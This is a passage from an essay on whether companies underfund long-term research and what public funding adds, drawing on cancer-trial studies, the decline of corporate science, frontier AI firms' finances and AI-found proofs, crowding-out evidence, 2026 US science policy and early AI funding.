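| Metastatic cancer (spread to distant organs) | 10% | 11,923 |
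| Regional cancer (spread nearby) | 50% | 10,404 |
| Localized cancer | 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | 523 |

They then compared 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Combinations with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. Differences in the number of patients or in the years of life lost to each cancer did not explain the pattern.

Early cancers might still offer fewer scientific leads. To test this, the economists used leukemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept blood counts and related measures as evidence that a drug works. These measures, called surrogate endpoints, stand in for survival, so a company can finish a trial without waiting to see how long patients live. In a sample of approved drugs, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53% of those for other cancers.

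Among blood cancers, trials did not become rarer as survival improved. Overall, blood cancers also had about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate. The numbers were similar where patients died quickly, because the surrogate endpoint used for blood cancers saved little time there. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials at every survival rate. This is good evidence that long waits reduce research.

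Even a perfectly patient government would rather have a cure sooner, so this pattern doesn't show that firms are too sensitive to the wait. The economists therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. Where five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years, nearly all had public funding.

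This comparison is weaker than the test with blood cancers. About half of the trials in the registry have no listed sponsor. Public agencies may also have chosen slow trials because companies avoided them, which would exaggerate the difference between public and corporate trials. But many publicly funded trials test new uses for existing drugs, so they partly follow companies' earlier choices, which would make the difference look smaller.

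The history of cancer prevention supports the same conclusion. American regulators had approved six drugs or vaccines for preventing cancer. Companies developed four of them using surrogate endpoints, and the other two relied mainly on publicly funded trials. Tamoxifen, for example, was already sold as a cancer treatment when a publicly funded trial showed that it could prevent breast cancer in high-risk women. No company had developed any of the six by paying for a long trial itself.

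The economists also estimated the loss from the waits. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers. If the others had kept pace, their five-year survival rates would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about 1.07 extra years of life per patient. For all Americans diagnosed in 2003, that is around 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

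The figure of 890,000 years measures what patients lost because trials took so long. Some of that loss would have occurred even if every firm had valued the future as much as society does, since faster trials bring any drug to patients sooner. It is therefore a mistake to attribute the whole figure to corporate short-termism, as people sometimes do.

The study also cannot separate impatience from the effect of patents, because both would reduce private trials where the wait is long. Budish and his co-authors say their results do not show which is more important. The distinction matters for AI, where a new method can reach customers within months, leaving little time for a patent to run down. We may be able to learn a lot about AI companies from the cancer result if impatience explains most of it, but little if patents do.

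### The decline of corporate science

People who think firms have become more short-sighted often point to the decline of the great corporate laboratories. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi measured this decline in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, using 452,297 scientific papers from 4,068 listed American companies between 1980 and 2006. Companies published less over time, partly because newer companies published little or nothing, but companies with established research programs cut back too. The fall was steepest for high-quality papers.

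Investors also came to value research less. A company's stock of publications added less to its market value than it once had, and acquirers paid less for the scientific capability of the firms they bought, but the value of patents did not fall. This pattern held across a wide range of industries, with biotechnology as a possible exception.

*Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, gives two reasons to doubt that companies were simply hiding their results. A company protecting commercial secrets would mainly hold back applied papers, but basic research papers fell more. Secrecy also would not make a company's scientific ability less valuable to a buyer.

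Science had not become less useful for invention either. Patents cited scientific papers as often as before, and the papers they cited were no older. The economists conclude that research became less profitable for large companies while remaining valuable to society.

They suggest several reasons for the decline. Universities and start-ups were producing more inventions that large companies could license or buy. In a survey of more than 6,000 American firms, 49% of those that had innovated between 2007 and 2009 said their most important new product had come from outside the firm. The 2015 version also links the decline to foreign competition and specialization. Companies facing more competition from Chinese imports cut back on science but patented more. Companies that narrowed their range of businesses published less, as Nelson's argument about broad firms would predict. These are associations,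 and being in trouble could lead a company both to narrow its business and to close its laboratory.

The economists also list short-termism as a possible cause, but the results give it little direct support. Research and patents both pay off in the future, so an impatient investor should have marked down both, not just research. A shift towards buying inventions from others explains the difference better. That shift may even be efficient, provided that somebody pays for the science behind those inventions.

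The decline also seems to have been limited to that period, or to listed companies. Business spending on basic research rose after 2000, which would be surprising if companies had been growing steadily more impatient.

### Share prices and owners

A 1985 study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found that, except in the oil industry, share prices rose when companies announced plans to invest more. If investors were impatient, prices should have fallen in response to long-term spending plans. Investors have also paid high prices for young biotechnology companies that spent heavily on research and had no profits, such as Genentech in its early days.

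Stein accepts that this is evidence against short-sighted investors, but argues that managers could still be short-sighted. A manager who requires a 27% return will announce only very good projects, which gives investors more reason to welcome the announcements. Start-ups are a special case, because their current earnings tell investors little about their future (w in the formula is small). Stein cites a joke among analysts of young technology companies that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive.

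*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains why shareholders who sell quickly may still care about the long term, despite the common worry that they won't. A company's share price can rise as soon as it makes a good investment, so a shareholder who sells next month can still gain from a project that pays off in ten years. The paper also considers how short-term trading could do harm. For example, trades unrelated to a company's prospects may make its share price more volatile, which could raise the cost of capital.

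If pressure from the stock market were the main problem, private companies should be less short-sighted about research. The evidence is mixed. Budish and his co-authors cite research by Shai Bernstein, who found that listed companies did lower-quality R&D than private ones, although he had no direct measure of how long their projects took. But Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found a similar decline in science among both listed and private European companies. And AT&T and Du Pont had outside shareholders when they built their famous laboratories.

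The second premise has weaker support than the first. There is good evidence that drug companies avoid projects with long waits, and reasonable evidence that they do so more than public funders. There is much less evidence that companies in general are impatient.

### Frontier AI companies

The finances of frontier AI companies do not look like those of impatient firms. OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026). Reports of its quarterly operating losses vary. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than $10.9 billion for the third quarter. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion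 for a quarter, compared with $567 million for Anthropic.

Anthropic is closer to profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company lost $693 million on its operations in the first half of 2026, though those operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. The headline loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting charge. But Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it currently earns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

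Investors in these companies are clearly willing to wait for profits, but that does not prove the companies fund slow research. A company can lose money for years while every project in its laboratory is meant to improve the next model.

Stein's model helps explain why these companies might have been patient so far, and why that could change. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, so a hostile takeover is very unlikely. The company also had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it should not need to sell new shares in a hurry. OpenAI spends much faster and depends more on raising money.

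On the other hand, as these companies mature, investors can learn more about their future from current results. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, more slowly than before, and Mowshowitz reports that its estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. If investors come to rely on quarterly figures, managers will have more reason to favor research that improves those figures.

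### Famous theorems with nothing to sell

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies solved several of the best-known problems in mathematics, even though theorems can't be sold. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI's models then proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

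On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, helped find it. Three days later, both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

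These results count against the idea that companies only pay for research that leads to a product. They are weaker evidence that companies are willing to wait years for a return, because the Navier–Stokes proof took less than four days of computing and brought OpenAI publicity as soon as it was published. The companies had spent years building the models, but with the aim of selling them.

The companies probably gained what Rosenberg described, a way to show outsiders that they are competent. Solving a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than a century is a very good way to do that. The gain in reputation can justify the work even if a company keeps none of the mathematical value. It also explains why a company would give the proof away, since a secret proof wouldn't impress outsiders.

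Many mathematicians were unhappy about this. On September 11, between the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but they objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks to show off their models. They held that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that the race to solve such problems was harming mathematics.

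The theorems are just as useful whatever the companies' motives. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture also settled two other central problems in the same field, and anyone can build on it. The medallists have a stronger argument about which research gets done. Drug companies ran more trials where a blood count could quickly show that a drug worked. A computer-checked proof of a famous problem gives AI companies a similarly quick and undisputed measure of success. A theory that makes a field easier to understand has no such measure, so companies may neglect it even if they are willing to wait for results.

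The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up its approach to Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied having seen that work. Whoever is right, disputes over credit like this one give academics a reason to keep quiet about promising ideas.

### Narrow, secret or short-term

Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) describes a broader retreat from open research. Meta announced drastic cuts to FAIR, the fundamental research unit it had launched ten years earlier. Google DeepMind stopped publishing technical details of its leading models and introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review for research papers. OpenAI and other companies increasingly preferred blog posts and product launches to peer-reviewed papers.

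This is an opinion piece by people who want more support for university research, and it offers examples instead of counts. The cuts at Meta could reflect impatience, or a judgment that the unit was not producing enough. A six-month embargo only delays a paper, although half a year is a long time in this field. Withholding a model's details hurts outside researchers more, because they cannot build on methods they have never seen.

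Even a perfectly patient company has a clear reason to keep its research secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and competitors built products on it. Keeping the next such discovery secret would let a company capture more of its value, and might make it more willing to pay for the work. Secrecy also makes corporate research harder to measure. Arora and his co-authors had good reasons to treat the fall in publications before 2006 as a sign that companies were doing less research, but at AI companies today a fall could just as easily mean that the research continues in private.

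The companies keep only some of their research secret. They published their mathematical proofs in full, and they publish safety papers. They mostly guard how they build their best models, because competitors could use that knowledge against them.

Their research is probably best described as narrow. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that cared only about next year's profits would hardly stake its future on such an ambitious goal. But the goal gives researchers a strong reason to work on whatever makes the company's own models more capable, and little reason to study other approaches. Because a general-purpose model earns money in many industries, its maker, like Nelson's broad firms, can profit from a wide range of discoveries, but only from those that improve the model.

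The distinction between impatience and narrowness matters to anyone deciding how to spend public money. Frontier companies already pay for some AI projects with payoffs more than a few years away, so a funder can't identify the gaps just by looking for long-term projects. Narrowness also leaves gaps in short-term research, such as questions that could be answered next year but would not improve any company's model or reputation.

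## What public funding adds, and where it fails

The case for public funding also depends on the money paying for research that would not otherwise happen. Suppose a government gives a university $10 million to study battery chemistry, and a foundation that had planned to spend $4 million on the same work gives that money to an art museum instead. Funding for battery research has grown by only $6 million. Economists call the lost $4 million crowding out and the remaining $6 million additionality.

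Public money can crowd out corporate research. It may pay for work that a firm was about to do anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* that it can also help competitors enter a market, which leaves an established firm with less to gain from its own research. If trained chemists are scarce, a government that hires more of them raises the wages firms must pay. But public research can also encourage corporate research, for example by showing a firm that a project it had dismissed as hopeless might work.

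### Kealey's case against public science

The biochemist Terence Kealey thinks crowding out is so severe that public funding of science does nothing for economic growth. In *The Case against Public Science* (Cato Unbound, 2013), he cites Britain, which led the world economy in the nineteenth century with almost no systematic government support for science, and the United States, which overtook it with similarly little. As late as 1940, private sources paid for $265 million of America's $346 million of R&D. The French and German governments spent heavily on science in the nineteenth century, but their economies did not catch up with Britain's. Britain and the United States began large-scale public funding after the world wars, but their long-run growth stayed at about 2% a year.

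Kealey also cites a 2003 OECD study of 21 economies from 1971 to 1998, which found that private R&D stimulated growth and public R&D did not. The study's economists called this surprising and speculated that public R&D might be crowding out private R&D.

None of this measures crowding out directly. Growth could be steady because public science had no effect, or because public science prevented a slowdown as the easier discoveries ran out. Total public R&D includes a lot of defense work, which Kealey himself considers of trivial economic benefit, so the weak link between total public R&D and growth is weak evidence about university science. The United States before 1940 is a poor example of a country that managed without public science because, as Bush noted, it relied on basic research from Europe, where by Kealey's own account some governments had funded research generously.

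Kealey also argues that Nelson and Arrow were wrong to think copying is cheap. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied 48 products that competitors had copied in the 1970s, and found that copying them cost 65% as much as inventing them on average and took 70% as long. One reason is that much technical knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot easily write it down. Kealey adds Rosenberg's point that firms must do their own research before they can understand anyone else's. He estimates that this research costs another 35% of the original invention, which makes copying as expensive as inventing.

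Mansfield's 65% usefully corrects the idea that copying is free. The 35% was not measured, and seems to have been chosen to bring the total to 100%. Copiers can also wait to see which inventions succeed, while inventors must also pay for the failures, and copiers' spending on their own research doesn't repay the inventor. Kealey replies that firms trade knowledge, and cites a survey in which ten of eleven American steel companies regularly swapped proprietary information with rivals. Trading works when each firm has something the other wants, but a firm whose discovery is useful mainly in distant industries may get nothing back.

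In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Public Goods and Crowding Out* (2013), Kealey agreed that for-profit firms cannot supply all the research society needs. He expects foundations and charities to supply most of the rest, and fears that government grants drive them away. However, according to Cato Unbound's *Why Philanthropy Comes Up Short* (2013), foundations' grants depend on income from their endowments, and many large foundations cancelled commitments or stopped making grants in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

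In *State will always need science* (Cato Unbound, 2013), David Guston doubts that firms lack money for research. He cites a 2004 tax holiday that let American companies bring home billions of dollars from abroad, which they spent on executive pay and dividends instead of R&D. This suggests that tax cuts alone would not produce much research, though it doesn't show how firms would respond if public laboratories closed.

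### Nelson's reply

Nelson reviewed Kealey's book on the subject in "A Science Funding Contrarian" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1997). The book sets out three "laws": countries spend a larger share of their income on R&D as they get richer, public funding of civilian R&D reduces private funding, and the reduction is larger than the public contribution.

Nelson agreed that science cut off from practical life is fruitless, that the linear model describes most technology badly, and that government attempts to develop civilian aircraft and computers had mostly been expensive failures. He also thought many economists would broadly accept the first law.

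But Nelson called the conclusion "wrongheaded and dangerous". Publicly funded research had produced enormous returns in American agriculture. Companies developed nearly all modern drugs with private money, but they relied heavily on public research. Nelson found it odd that someone trained in biochemistry and medicine had missed this. He also thought corporate support for basic research was fragile, because large electronics companies had cut their support once global competition meant that rivals could use the results.

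His main argument was Arrow's point that a finding costs almost nothing to share, so society loses something whenever an owner restricts access, no matter how hard the finding is to copy. So even if firms can profit from basic research, it doesn't follow that they should be the ones to pay for it.

This is a good answer to Kealey's point about copying, but not to his point about crowding out. Nelson's examples of successful public programs cannot show what private funders would have done without them. To learn that, economists needed cases in which public funding rose or fell for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was.

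### Grants near the cutoff

Governments and companies tend to favor the same promising fields, so public and private research would often grow together even if public funding had no effect. Azoulay and his co-authors used the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to get around this problem.

The NIH has 27 institutes and centers, most of which deal with a disease or a part of the body. About 180 committees of scientists, each covering a scientific field, score the applications. The agency ranks each committee's applications by score, and each institute funds its applications in order of rank until its money runs out. The last application to get a grant is usually hardly better than the first to miss out.

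Suppose ten applications to study cell signaling in cancer fall close to the cutoff. On average, about five would get grants. If seven do, that area has received two extra grants, largely by luck. The economists added up these extra grants for each combination of disease, scientific field and year, and looked at what drug and biotechnology companies patented between 1980 and 2012.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. To allow for crowding out, this count includes company patents in related areas whether or not they cited NIH-funded work. If the grants had simply replaced corporate projects, a fall in other patents would have offset the increase in those that built on public research, but the total rose.

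Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, the kind of spillover Nelson had predicted. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) also reports that basic and applied grants led to patents about equally often, so a grant's official category was a poor guide to whether companies would use the research.

Trajtenberg's complaint about average returns also doesn't apply to this study, because grants near the cutoff are the ones that a slightly larger or smaller budget would affect. But patent counts are a limited measure, since a few patents are worth a great deal and most are worth little, and they don't measure whether patients became healthier. Companies might also have moved scientists from other areas into those that got lucky with funding, a possibility the economists examine separately. The study is still strong evidence against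 Kealey's claim that public money displaces more than it adds, at least in medicine.

### Papers, patents and people

Results from outside medicine are less encouraging. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied 3,372 listed American companies from 1980 to 2015. They separated three things universities produce: published knowledge, inventions and trained scientists. More funding for a university may increase all three, but each may affect companies differently.

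The economists needed changes in university research that were not caused by new technological opportunities, so they used the congressional subcommittees that set agency budgets. When the party make-up of a subcommittee changes, the budgets of its agencies tend to change too, whatever is happening in science. A chemical company and a software company depend on research funded by different agencies, so the same political change affects them differently. The economists used the part of each agency's budget that politics predicted to estimate how companies responded.

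The table shows the estimated effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much each quantity typically varies. "Leading scientists" are those listed in a directory of accomplished researchers.

| Increase in what universities produce | Company's patents | Company's papers | Leading scientists it employs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant published research | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
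| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| Relevant PhD graduates | +53% | +22% | +9% |

Profits rose with the supply of PhD graduates and fell as university patents increased. The economists think profits fell mainly because start-ups use university inventions to compete with established companies. Companies at the forefront of their technology benefited more from PhDs than others did, and reacted less to university inventions. The study later appeared in *Management Science* as *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, but the figures here come from the 2023 version.

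These results are a problem for the simplest case for public funding, which is that governments pay for knowledge, scientists publish it, and any company can use it. Established companies responded to people, who can work for only one employer at a time, and to inventions, which universities can patent, but hardly to the published knowledge. Arora and his co-authors conclude that the public science that matters to companies isn't a public good in the economist's sense, meaning something everyone can use at once and nobody can easily keep to themselves.

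Governments still have a reason to fund university research, because it trains scientists. Training also has an appropriability problem, since companies have little reason to pay for general scientific training that graduates can take to a competitor. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) argued that public funding of open-ended university science in effect subsidizes corporate R&D by training the people companies hire. Those people also spread unwritten techniques when they change jobs. Students become scientists largely by doing research, so a government that paid only for teaching would probably produce worse scientists.

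The finding about published research may also understate its value. The study covered only established, listed companies, so it missed what start-ups gained directly. The economists matched papers to companies using just 25 broad scientific fields, although they got similar results when they matched PhD dissertations in the same way. Companies also learn from published science which approaches won't work, which can save them a lot of money without leading to a patent or a paper.

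The loss of corporate patents is a case of crowding out, but not necessarily a loss to society. If a university invention helps a start-up sell a better product, customers gain even though the established company does less research. The National Research Council also described races in which companies duplicate one another's work to patent a week earlier, and society loses little if one of them drops out.

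The change in the mix of what universities produce is more worrying. Between 1981 and 2016, American universities' scientific papers increased by about 75% and their PhD dissertations more than doubled, while their patents increased 25-fold from a small base. Universities have therefore expanded fastest in patenting, the activity that seems most likely to replace corporate research.

Arora and his co-authors found that public science stimulated corporate research more in the life sciences than elsewhere, and they warn against applying the NIH results to other industries. They do cite one encouraging study from outside medicine, in which Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan examined windfall grants to firms from the Department of Energy's research program. For every patent the recipients produced, other organizations produced three more. Older studies of crowding out reach conflicting conclusions,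 partly because economists have used the term for such different things. The evidence suggests that public money usually adds to the total amount of research, but that how much it adds depends on the field and on whether it pays for training, open science or inventions to sell.

### Public funders' own horizons

Governments can wait a long time for results, as the National Cancer Institute did with its 18-year prostate cancer trial. But a typical NIH research grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project that the scientist has described in advance. Scientists who want another grant are under pressure to produce results within that time.

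*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, studied the effect of such terms. Manso's theory was that people explore unfamiliar ideas only if their funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The paper compared the NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private charity whose terms come close to what the theory calls for. The institute chooses scientists instead of projects and lets them change direction whenever they like. Appointments lasted five years, and the institute usually renewed them at least once. Scientists who lost their appointment got two more years of funding to wind down their work.

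The study followed biologists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s. The economists compared changes in these biologists' work over time with changes in the work of scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to comparison scientists whose records most resembled the Hughes investigators'. They estimated that a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Hughes investigators also moved into topics that were new to them.

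The scientists the institute funded also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than even their least-cited earlier work. Greater risk-taking would explain both the additional successes and the additional failures, whereas the institute's skill at picking people who were about to do great things would explain only the successes.

The comparison cannot show which of the terms made the difference, because Hughes investigators got generous funding and a famous name as well as time and freedom. They were also an elite group, and less accomplished scientists might use the same freedom less well. Still, the results give public funders a good reason to try longer grants. They also complicate the third premise, since in this case a private charity was more patient than a government.

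### Why committees play safe

Most public research agencies rely on peer review, in which other scientists judge each proposal. Averaging their scores tends to penalize ideas that divide opinion. Suppose five reviewers each give a sound but unexciting proposal 7 out of 10. A more unusual proposal gets two 10s and three 3s, for an average of 5.8. If the agency can fund only one, it chooses the first.

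Reviewers may also dislike novelty itself. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran a grant competition at an American university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. This could be good judgment, since many novel ideas are bad, but the researchers did not track how the projects turned out.

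There is also evidence that peer reviewers can identify stronger projects. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that those with better review scores produced more highly cited papers and more patents, even after accounting for the applicants' past records. But Li and Agha could not observe what the rejected projects would have achieved, and the best unconventional ideas may be among them. It seems reasonable to keep peer review for most grants and set aside some money for other methods. For example, individual program managers choose the projects at DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research.

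Public funders can also lose patience with a whole field, as Britain did with AI after the critical Lighthill report of 1973.

### The White House science strategy of 2026

The US government made many of these criticisms of its own grants in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, published *Science: A New Golden Age*, a strategy intended as a successor to Bush's 1945 report. Kratsios (2026) argues that public agencies fund research badly. Unlike Kealey, however, he does not think government should leave science alone. He accepts that private investors will not pay for some valuable research, "particularly research that promises only slow, diffuse returns".

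According to Kratsios, federal agencies rely too much on short project grants, and review panels that seek consensus discourage ambitious ideas. Researchers spend nearly half their working hours on administration, and some grants take almost two years to arrive. He recommends more long-term grants for individual scientists, faster decisions on small grants, and "golden tickets" that would let one reviewer save a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. In the example above, either reviewer who gave a 10 could have saved the stranger proposal. He also wants agencies to run controlled experiments on their own funding methods, which would help answer some questions the Hughes study left open.

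The White House gave agencies 90 days, until October, to submit plans (*OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, 2026). *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that an accompanying budget memo told agencies to shift their spending towards foundational research and to put physical science ahead of life science.

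FAS's *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* called the strategy a serious and constructive attempt to rethink how the country organizes science. But critics in Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's golden age of science report* said it showed little respect for basic research that industry would not fund. Neal Lane, who ran the NSF in the 1990s, objected to the strategy's dismissive treatment of peer review.

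Several of the recommendations fit the evidence well. The case for longer grants, for example, is close to what Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso found. But the strategy came out while the administration was disrupting the agencies that would have to implement it.

#### The Genesis Mission

The largest new program is the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. The Trump administration announced it in November 2025 without a defined budget. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 agencies committed more than $5 billion to it and chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Kratsios wants it to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade.

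Much of the $5 billion looks like a transfer from other science rather than additional research funding. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. The transfer could be worthwhile if AI makes scientists far more productive, but its benefits should be compared with those of the projects that lose funding. The program is also mainly about using AI in other sciences, so the $5 billion is a poor measure of public support for research on AI itself.

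#### Fewer NSF grants

The shortfall in NSF awards that Grant Witness reported in June lasted through the summer. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the agency was still more than $1 billion behind on grants on September 21, nine days before the fiscal year ended.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had made 5,684 new awards by August 19 and seemed likely to finish the year with about 6,100, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report based on *Nature*'s coverage. That total would be 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the lowest since the early 1980s.

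This cut was larger than the one Congress had agreed to. The administration had asked for a 57% cut to the NSF's budget for fiscal year 2026, but lawmakers agreed to only about 3%, according to Insight Into Academia's *Congress Pushes Back on Trump’s Science Cuts, Offering Stability for University Research*. Both parties supported the deal, Zhang (2026) reported in *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts*.

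The decline in awards had two main causes. About $1 billion of the NSF's $8.8 billion budget went into a central account that its ordinary grant programs could not use. An NSF employee told *Nature* that most of that money was for a program of major research challenges in areas such as AI and advanced materials. The NSF also began paying for most grants in full at the start instead of year by year. A five-year grant worth $100,000 a year used to take $100,000 from the first year's budget, but now takes $500,000, so the same budget pays for fewer new projects.

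An NSF spokesperson said the agency was concentrating on larger and longer grants. That is defensible, since a scientist who has already received all the money need not fear a cut in year three. The effect of up-front payment should also fade, because grants already paid in full don't draw on later budgets. The $1 billion is harder to defend as a way of giving scientists more freedom, because it moves money from questions that researchers propose to priorities that officials choose. Kratsios told Congress that he did not know the details of the delayed grants, but that the NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

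If Arora and his co-authors are right, the most serious economic damage could come from training fewer PhD students. NSF grants to professors often pay for their doctoral students, and PhD graduates were the part of public science that companies used most. Kratsios does recommend expanding the NSF's graduate fellowships, which students can take to any university, and this might make up for some of the loss.

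The cuts were also uneven. By August, the NSF's division for the social and behavioral sciences, which the White House had proposed closing, had made 84 new awards, about 11% of its usual number. Most were for AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, and none were for economics, political science or sociology.

#### Political appointees and grant decisions

In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would give political appointees the final say on research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). Kratsios defended it by saying that too few applicants were proposing groundbreaking work. He promised the NSF would continue to choose grants on merit.

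The government received almost half a million comments on the rule, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Song (2026), in *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, reports that the rule would also restrict work with foreign scientists. A physicist who helped researchers from many countries discover the Higgs boson particle told her that the rule would have stifled that discovery. *The Trump Administration’s Plan To Politicize Federal Grants Would Harm American Health* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argued that the rule would break the laws on how agencies make regulations. Lane pointed out that the rule would bind every agency, whereas earlier guidance had let the NSF write its own version.

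An appointee could in principle rescue a bold proposal that a cautious panel had rejected, but golden tickets would do the same and leave the decision to someone who understands the science. Appointees also usually leave office with the president who chose them, so a scientist planning ten years of work would have to wonder what the next administration will want. The rule could therefore make public funding more short-sighted, the fault the strategy set out to correct.

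Some lawmakers suspected that the White House was already influencing decisions. At a hearing in July, Democrats asked whether Kratsios's office was overriding the NSF's choices. He denied that it reviewed individual grants, but Representative George Whitesides said he had information that it did.

Congress has been the NSF's main protection. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) finds that the agency's standing within the executive branch has collapsed over the past twenty years, while the congressional committees that set its budget have kept defending it. At the start of December 2026, the Senate's committee, unlike the House, was proposing a modest increase for the NSF. According to the American Institute of Physics news service, Congress faced a December 11 budget deadline and had not yet decided what to do about White House control over grants.

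## How far public money built AI

NSF-funded university research contributed to today's AI, but Canadian agencies, the US Air Force, telephone companies, Google and people who bought video games also paid for the work behind it. The largest American public programs mostly backed methods that today's leading systems do not use. Supporters of public research funding often cite AI as their best example, but the claim in Fortune (2025) that systems like ChatGPT "sprouted from NSF-funded fundamental university research" is only partly true.

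### Private beginnings

The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the Rockefeller Foundation supported with $7,500. According to the National Research Council, companies also helped start the workshop. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs had inspired the organizer, John McCarthy, with his papers on chess-playing machines, and his reputation strengthened the proposal. Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM both signed it, and their companies paid for their researchers to attend.

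IBM and AT&T soon lost interest in AI. An internal IBM report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for it. According to the National Research Council, both companies cut back when they realized that fundamental work might produce nothing to sell for more than a decade.

The military was already paying for some of the best early results. The Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, supported the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. At MIT, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky asked the head of a military-funded laboratory for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and agreed to supervise some of the laboratory's graduate students in return. McCarthy developed the programming language LISP there. Later languages, including Java, adopted its automatic memory management, so a very small grant had benefits far outside AI.

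### ARPA's support for university laboratories

In 1962 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing research office that turned AI from a few small projects into a large field. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, told the military that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems. But he defined the subject so broadly that, for the first 10 to 15 years, researchers could work with little thought of immediate applications. One computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

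Most of the money went to MIT, Stanford, the Stanford Research Institute and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon wrote that such support "had not been in our wildest imaginings". Without ARPA, AI research would probably have continued on grants from the Navy, the Air Force and foundations, but on a much smaller scale. IBM and AT&T had just decided against funding AI research, so there was little private work for public money to crowd out.

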